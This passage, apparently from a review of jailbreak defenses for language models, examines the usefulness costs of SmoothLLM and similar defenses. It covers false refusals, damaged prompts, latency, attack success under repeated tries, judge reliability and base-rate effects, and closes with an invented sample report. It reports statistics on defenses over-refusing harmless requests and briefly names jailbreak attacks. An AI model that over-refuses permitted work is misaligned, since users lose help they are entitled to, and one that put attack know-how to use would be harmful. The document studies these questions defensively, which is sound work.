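Wang and colleagues tested SmoothLLM with 10% swaps on Llama 3, using 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. They state only the highest false refusal rate in their comparison, 22.1% for a version of the filter SelfDefend. They score the other guardrails on a scale from 0 for that rate to 1 for the lowest. SmoothLLM scores 0.49, so it must have refused at least 11% of the prompts. Because SmoothLLM relies on the model's own refusals, Llama 3 may have refused some of these prompts without it.

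Gradient Cuff scored 0.55 on the same scale, which implies at least 10%. It also had the highest false refusal rate on AlpacaEval, at 8.3%, compared with 2% to 3% in its developers' tests.

SmoothLLM gave little protection in return. Across nine attacks, the average success rate on Llama 3 rose from 23.7% without a defense to 30.3% with SmoothLLM. The rise came from ActorAttack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. Its success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%, though this may partly reflect how the test applied SmoothLLM's edits and vote to a conversation. Across the other eight attacks, the average fell only slightly, from 23.8% to 23.0%. SmoothLLM did reduce GCG's success rate from 13% to 2%.

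Two newer papers confirm that ordinary benchmarks can miss false refusals. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defenses on diffusion language models. With Self-Reminder and RPO, which add protective text to the prompt, the models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, math and programming questions on average, but their refusal rates on XSTest rose by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points, respectively. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) also found high false refusal rates on XSTest, especially for rule-based defenses and those that use a model to check the request or answer.

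Neither Self-Reminder nor RPO damages the user's text, so these numbers don't transfer directly to perturbation defenses. Random edits could make the problem worse, because they can hide the words that show a request is innocent. If typos garble "I run a small shop" but leave "shoplifting methods" readable, the request looks like it came from a thief. Ji et al. and Lin et al. tested only general instructions, so their work doesn't measure this possible weakness of SemanticSmooth and Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing.

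### Which requests suffer most

The clearest evidence comes from requests with exact instructions. With the same 10% swaps, Llama 2 kept 75% of its AlpacaEval score but only 32% of its InstructionFollowing score. GPT-3.5 kept 84% and 63%, respectively. As in the RESTA tests, AlpacaEval's judge probably doesn't mark down small lapses.

Accuracy also falls on specialist questions. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* found that most defenses significantly reduced accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, particularly in health and law. Retokenization was among the defenses with substantial drops, even though it leaves every letter in place. A defense can therefore lower accuracy without removing any information from the question.

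Rewriting tends to lose conditions and qualifiers. Vicuna's summary of an InstructionFollowing prompt for a film review in lower-case English dropped the requirement to use English. This is harmless when English is the default, but the same omission would matter to someone who wanted an answer in Korean. Vicuna also translated into French a PAIR prompt about a businessman who seemed to have died of natural causes. The translation left out "natural", so it was no longer clear what the detective was supposed to explain.

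The rewriter's instructions also affect the loss. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased prompts for itself under Jain and colleagues' original defense, its InstructionFollowing accuracy fell from 60.8% to 40.7%. With SemanticSmooth's paraphrasing instructions, it fell only to 50.4%. The original defense's 100-token limit may have made the paraphrases omit some requirements.

These comparisons don't report separate scores for numbers, names or code, so the case for losses there rests mostly on reasoning about how the edits work. Ten of SmoothLLM's 100 replacement characters are digits, so a swapped digit becomes a different digit about 9% of the time. The prompt then still looks intact, and the model answers the wrong question. In the other cases, the error may be detectable, and a careful model could reply with a request to repeat the number. Errors in names are harder to detect, since 52 of the 100 characters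 are letters and an unfamiliar surname with one wrong letter still looks like a surname.

Character swaps would probably hurt coding requests badly. If a user asks for help debugging a 300-character function, swapping 5% of the characters adds about 15 new errors. A model can often repair a misspelled variable name but cannot determine whether the original had "<" or ">". Questions about spelling have a similar problem, because the swaps change the spelling the user is asking about.

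Less common languages are likely to fare worse than English. Ji and colleagues chose French for their translation step because the models perform well in it, yet Llama 2's InstructionFollowing accuracy still fell from 44.7% to 20.4% when it translated every prompt. An English word usually stays readable after a character swap changes one letter, but a single Chinese character can be a whole word, so swapping it removes the word. A 10% edit rate that is tolerable in English could therefore remove much of a Chinese prompt's meaning.

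### Time and computation

These are some reported times per prompt, in seconds:

| Source | Defense | No defense | With defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Disrupt-and-Rectify, 2 copies | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Lin and colleagues | Disrupt-and-Rectify, 10 copies | 0.7 | 7.7 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Perplexity filter | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Cheng and colleagues | SmoothLLM | 0.85 | 2.10 |
| Cheng and colleagues | SelfDenoise | 0.85 | 3.45 |
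| Cheng and colleagues | Erase-and-check | 0.85 | 4.20 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that their method adds no significant overhead, which is hard to reconcile with an elevenfold delay at the standard setting. Two copies added much less overhead and did nearly as well against GCG.

Even the 7.7 seconds may be too low, because it leaves only about 0.07 seconds per copy for the repair step, in which a language model writes out the whole prompt again. In the published SemanticSmooth paper, that method took more than six times as long as SmoothLLM, which does no rewriting. Lin and colleagues may have left the repair step out of their timing, or run it much more efficiently.

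Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. In Robey and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, two copies took 3.3 seconds and ten took 4.4. Wang and colleagues found that most guardrails added no more than about half a second. SmoothLLM was one of the slower ones, but it was in roughly the faster half of that group and much faster than Gradient Cuff.

Average times also don't capture a delay that chat users would notice. An ordinary chatbot shows its answer as it writes, so the first words appear almost at once. SmoothLLM cannot show anything until the copies have finished and the judge has counted the votes. If an answer takes 30 seconds to write, the user would see nothing for 30 seconds, even if all the copies ran perfectly in parallel. A system that uses the copies only for the vote could stop each one after a few words, then show the real answer as the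 model writes it.

### Different answers to the same question

None of these comparisons measures how much answers vary when a user repeats a request, but the variation can be roughly estimated from the edit rates. At a 10% edit rate, swaps alter a digit in about 42% of copies of the train question. If SmoothLLM returns the answer to one random copy, then about half the time a user who asks twice will get one answer based on the right numbers and one based on damaged numbers.

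Some users would discover the problem by repeating a question to check the answer, but others would ask once and trust the result. Chatbots already vary their wording, but a change to the numbers in the prompt is more serious than a change in the style of the answer. Answering the original prompt removes this source of variation, except when the vote is so close that the same request sometimes passes and sometimes doesn't.

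### Newer and larger models

All the SmoothLLM scores above come from models released in 2023 or 2024, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. More capable models may lose less, as GPT-3.5 did, because they are better at guessing what a misspelled word should be and at following instructions to rewrite a prompt. They still cannot recover a lost digit, so the loss on requests that depend on exact text would shrink but not disappear.

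Voting would take much more compute with models that reason at length. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer, ten copies require 53,000 tokens instead of 5,300. Stopping each copy early would save less than it does with older models, because the decision to refuse may come only at the end of the reasoning. Such a model might also use more tokens to interpret a garbled prompt.

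The results also come from benchmark prompts rather than a service with real users. InstructionFollowing consists of short, self-contained tasks in English. A contract, a spreadsheet or a thousand lines of code contains many more details that a random edit could damage, and the user may not easily notice which one changed.

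## How to report safety gains and usefulness losses together

A defense that refuses every request blocks every attack but is useless. The same is true of SmoothLLM when it is set to replace every character, an example given by Robey and colleagues. Both would get a perfect score if attack success were the only measure, as it often is. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 rated attacks by success rate alone.

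### Existing proposals

Robey and colleagues set out four requirements for a defense: it should stop attacks, including those designed against it; let the model keep producing useful text; need no retraining and few extra queries; and work with both open and closed models.

Wang and colleagues score guardrails on security, efficiency and utility, using five measurements: attack success, the share of attacks that pass the guardrail (whether or not the model then refuses), extra delay, extra memory and false refusals. For audio models, Feng and colleagues report attack success, false refusals and delay together.

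All three proposals cover safety, usefulness and efficiency, but their measures of usefulness have gaps. Wang et al. and Feng et al. count refusals but not wrong answers. Robey et al. measure accuracy, which doesn't separate wrong answers from refusals. None of the three adjusts for how rare attacks are.

Overhead figures can also mislead if they include refused requests. Feng and colleagues' guard model handled some requests faster because blocked requests skip answer generation. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) likewise attributes part of the low overhead of restrictive defenses to harmless requests that they cut short. Reporting the time per answered request avoids this error.

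### Same settings, whole curve

Safety and usefulness figures should come from the same settings. Otherwise, they may describe a combination that no single configuration achieves. SmoothLLM cut GCG's attack success rates to below 1% using character swaps, but its main usefulness plot shows inserts and patches, which lowered InstructionFollowing scores less than swaps did in Ji and colleagues' tests.

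Reporting a single setting also lets people pick one that makes the defense look good. *Blind, Not Weak* instead varies the strength of five guards over their full range. For four of them, the only setting that kept false refusals within 35% blocked nothing. Reporting one setting per guard could not have shown whether a better threshold would fix the problem.

A small change in a defense's strength can greatly change how many attacks it catches. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal signals. On Llama 2, one detector caught 11.4% of the prompts from a suffix attack when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all the attack prompts when it flagged 7.6% of harmless ones.

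The curve should also include a simple baseline that refuses a random share of all requests. In Lin and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM roughly halved Qwen2.5's accuracy but cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate only from 60% to 53%. Refusing about half of all requests at random would have reduced accuracy as much and cut the attack's success rate to about 30%. Random refusal should not be used as an actual defense, because an attacker could get past it by asking again. But a defense that does worse than random refusal on a single try adds very little safety for the usefulness it loses.

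### Sorting the answers

A model can respond to a harmless request with a correct answer, a wrong answer, a refusal or a useless reply. A report should count these separately because they call for different fixes. Lighter edits to the prompt may reduce wrong answers, while a different voting threshold may reduce refusals. Users can also see a refusal but may not realize that a confident answer responds to a question the defense has damaged.

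Confused replies to garbled prompts can make a defense look good on both safety and usefulness. A good judge marks such a reply safe if the request was harmful, and a test that counts only refusals as failures passes it if the request was harmless. Scoring replies to harmful and harmless requests with the same categories, including one for unusable replies, prevents this.

The report should name the judge, its version and its threshold for success. Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that translates requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by phrase matching and 2.7% when judged by a model. Of the 50 Vicuna answers they inspected, 31 only translated the request back into English. Model judges also make mistakes. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that a widely used judge had marked harmful, and only three met their stricter test of whether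 someone could act on them.

A judge that works well on fluent text may have had little exposure to replies to garbled prompts, so people should check a sample of its decisions on the defended system's own answers. If the defense uses a judge in its vote, a different judge should do the final scoring.

Every rate also needs a baseline. Maple and colleagues report each attack's success rate beside the rate of unsafe answers to the same requests without an attack. False refusal rates likewise need to be reported beside the undefended model's rate. The two undefended models in *Blind, Not Weak* already refused 25.8% and 53% of harmless requests, so a false refusal rate of 55% with a defense would be an increase of 29.2 percentage points for the first and 2 for the second.

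The false-alarm rate also depends on where the harmless requests come from. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions. On prompts from real users, the detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model, so an operator relying on the curated figure would have expected less than half the false alarms that occurred.

### The attacker's knowledge and number of tries

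An attack success rate means little unless readers know whether the attacker had the model's weights or only its answers, whether the attacker knew about the defense, and how many tries were allowed. Replayed attacks and attacks designed to beat the defense need separate results.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much an attack's success rate can depend on the number of tries. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, while DeepInception, which uses nested fictional scenes, succeeded 32% of the time. But the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 answers per request, and DeepInception only one. When both were limited to five answers, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. The second test also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers doesn't explain the whole reversal.

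Attacks have settings too, and an attacker can try several. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) measured the share of requests for which at least one version of an attack succeeded. This share was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the success rate of the best single version.

A fair report would give success rates after, for example, one, ten and 100 tries, and allow the plain harmful request the same number of tries. It should also specify whether it counts requests that got at least one harmful answer or individual harmful answers.

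### What a certificate needs beside it

A certified radius is easy to misread without further details:

| What to state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Whether the certificate covers a verdict or an answer | Taking a stable alarm as a promise about what the chatbot will write |
| The unit | Treating two characters as equal to two tokens |
| Any assumption about attacks | Applying SmoothLLM's proof to role-play, which violates its assumption |
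| The number of altered copies | Expecting ten copies to give a guarantee that took a million |
| The confidence level | Treating a statistical estimate as certain |
| How often the system abstains | Averaging over only the easy requests |

A smoothed system abstains when no result has a clear enough lead among the altered copies. Suppose it certifies 60 of 100 requests with an average radius of two tokens and abstains on the other 40. If each abstention counts as a radius of zero, the average over all 100 requests is 1.2 tokens.

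Certified and tested figures belong in separate columns because a certificate gives a minimum for the true robustness and a test gives a maximum. Chen and colleagues intend the true figure to lie between the two, which holds only if the certificate and the test allow the attacker the same changes.

### Sampling error

Many jailbreak tests use only 50 harmful requests. If none of 50 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 6%. To find the highest rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set the chance of 50 straight failures to 5%:

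$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 5.8\%$$

If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attacks without a success. Both figures hold only if the attacks are independent, so 24 near-identical requests for bomb-making instructions provide much less evidence than 24 different requests.

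Results can also vary between runs on the same requests. Chen and colleagues ran one version of their attack three times on the same 50 requests, changing only the random seed, and it succeeded 42%, 82% and 4% of the time. A confidence interval calculated from any one of these runs would exclude the other two results. Evaluators should therefore repeat the whole attack several times and report each result.

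Small usefulness losses are easier to detect if the defended and undefended systems answer the same questions. Suppose that on 500 questions, a defense spoils 30 right answers and corrects 10 wrong ones, a net loss of four percentage points. If each system had answered a different set of 500 questions and scored around 50%, chance would typically produce a difference of about three points. When both answer the same questions, chance typically produces a difference of about 1.3 points, so a four-point loss is good evidence of real damage.

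### When attacks are rare

Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a defense causes the model to refuse or wrongly answer 5% of harmless requests, all of which it would have answered well without the defense. Out of a million requests, the defense ruins the responses to about 50,000 harmless ones, or about 50 for every attack.

The defense doesn't prevent a harmful answer each time it faces an attack, because the undefended model already refuses some attacks and the defended one still misses some. If π is the share of requests that are attacks and s the share of harmless requests spoiled, then

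$$\frac{\text{harmless requests spoiled}}{\text{harmful answers prevented}} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,s}{\pi\,(\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}})}$$

If the defense cuts attack success from 40% to 10%, it spoils about 167 harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents. Two changes can reduce this number. The system can use the altered copies only for the vote and answer the original prompt, which leaves only false refusals, say 1% of harmless requests. Or it can apply the defense only to requests that a detector finds suspicious. Suppose that detector flags 90% of attacks and 2% of harmless requests, and the defense spoils 5% of the flagged harmless ones. For a million requests, the results would be:

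| Arrangement | Harmless requests spoiled | Harmful answers prevented | Spoiled per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter every request | 50,000 | 300 | 167 |
| Vote on copies, answer the original | 10,000 | 300 | 33 |
| Alter only suspicious requests | 1,000 | 270 | 4 |

The last row is probably too favorable. The detector will tend to flag questions about drugs or security, which the model is already close to refusing. If the defense spoiled 20% of these questions instead of 5%, the ratio would be about 15. An attacker could also learn to avoid the detector.

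The best arrangement depends on how serious the harm is. If one harmful answer is as bad as 100 spoiled requests, altering every request does more harm than good, and altering only suspicious requests is best. If one harmful answer is as bad as 1,000 spoiled requests, altering every request is best because it prevents 30 more harmful answers. Preventing a rude joke might not justify spoiling even four honest requests, while preventing usable instructions for a biological weapon could justify spoiling far more than 167.

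The table counts each attack once. If attackers keep trying until they succeed, the defense prevents fewer harmful answers and spoils just as many harmless requests.

Some detector studies already account for how rare attacks are. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measures how many jailbreaks a detector catches when it flags only 0.1% of harmless prompts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector that ranked an attack above a non-attack 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised 12 false alarms for every true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, only about one alarm in 250 would be true.

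### The case for and against a single score

An operator has to choose one system, so they must weigh safety against usefulness. A combined score with published weights at least lets others see and dispute that weighing. It can also keep an overcautious defense from ranking first on attack success alone. *ASGuard* (2025) reports that a defense called Circuit Breaker cut attack success on Llama 3.1 to 0%. But Circuit Breaker refused so many harmless requests that it scored only 30.6 on a measure that penalizes such refusals, while ASGuard scored 71.8.

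Wang and colleagues' composite score shows how a single number can hide weak protection against attacks. The score averages five measurements, each rescaled so that the worst guardrail gets 0 and the best gets 1. SmoothLLM and one version of GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before it decides, both score 0.57, although attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time with SmoothLLM and 14.1% with GuardReasoner. SmoothLLM makes up the difference mainly by using less memory and adding less delay. By the same formula, having no guardrail would score about 0.68, ahead of seven of the 13 guardrails.

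The rescaling also makes each score depend on which other guardrails are in the comparison. Gradient Cuff now leads SmoothLLM by 0.71 to 0.57, but adding a guardrail that stopped no attacks would raise SmoothLLM's score to 0.74 and put it ahead.

Nguyen and colleagues oppose a single indicator because it can hide what each factor contributes. They would separately report compliance, severity of harm, the resources the attacker needs and sensitivity to settings. As a practical compromise, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares 15 defenses against 19 attacks and recommends three combinations, one each for systems where security, usefulness or memory matters most.

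A report that includes a combined score should use fixed units, such as harmful answers and spoiled requests per million, and show whether the ranking changes under other reasonable weights. The report should always give the separate figures and include the undefended model.

### A sample report

The defense in this example is invented, and so is every number in both tables. It adds Gaussian noise of size σ to 100 copies of a user's picture, and the model answers the user's question about each copy. A second model labels the answers harmful or harmless, and the system returns a random answer from the majority side. All results are percentages:

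| σ | Harmless: right | Harmless: wrong | Harmless: refused | Harmless: unusable | Harmful answers, no attack | Harmful answers, attack, 1 try | Harmful answers, attack, 20 tries | Certified: harmless verdict within distance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 70 | 24 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 62 | 81 | None |
| 0.1 | 66 | 27 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 41 | 66 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 33 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 23 | 49 | 55 |
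| 0.5 | 39 | 45 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 44 | 71 |

The second table gives the conditions of the invented test:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 1,000 questions about users' own photographs, 300 of them on sensitive subjects. At σ = 0.25, the system refuses 3% of the ordinary questions and 16% of the sensitive ones. |
| Harmful requests | 200 different requests, each tested with an ordinary picture and an attacked one |
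| Attacker | Has the model's weights, knows the defense and optimizes the picture with the noise in place. May change each color value by up to 16/255, far beyond the certified distance. |
| Tries | The rates count requests that drew at least one harmful answer. |
| Judge | A named model and version, separate from the labeler in the defense. It agreed with two human reviewers on 93% of 200 answers, including garbled ones. |
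| Certificate | Covers the harmless verdict, not the wording of the answer or the labeler's mistakes. Euclidean distance, with the text prompt fixed; 100 copies; 99.9% confidence. |
| Abstentions | 9% of harmful requests at σ = 0.25, counted as not certified |
| Cost per answered request | 100 answers instead of one, and 3.1 seconds instead of 0.9 on an otherwise idle machine |
| Sampling error | At 95% confidence, up to about 3 points for harmless requests and 7 for harmful ones |
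| Effect per million requests at σ = 0.25, if 1,000 are attacks with one try each | About 120,000 fewer right answers and 390 fewer harmful ones, or 307 right answers lost for each harmful answer prevented |
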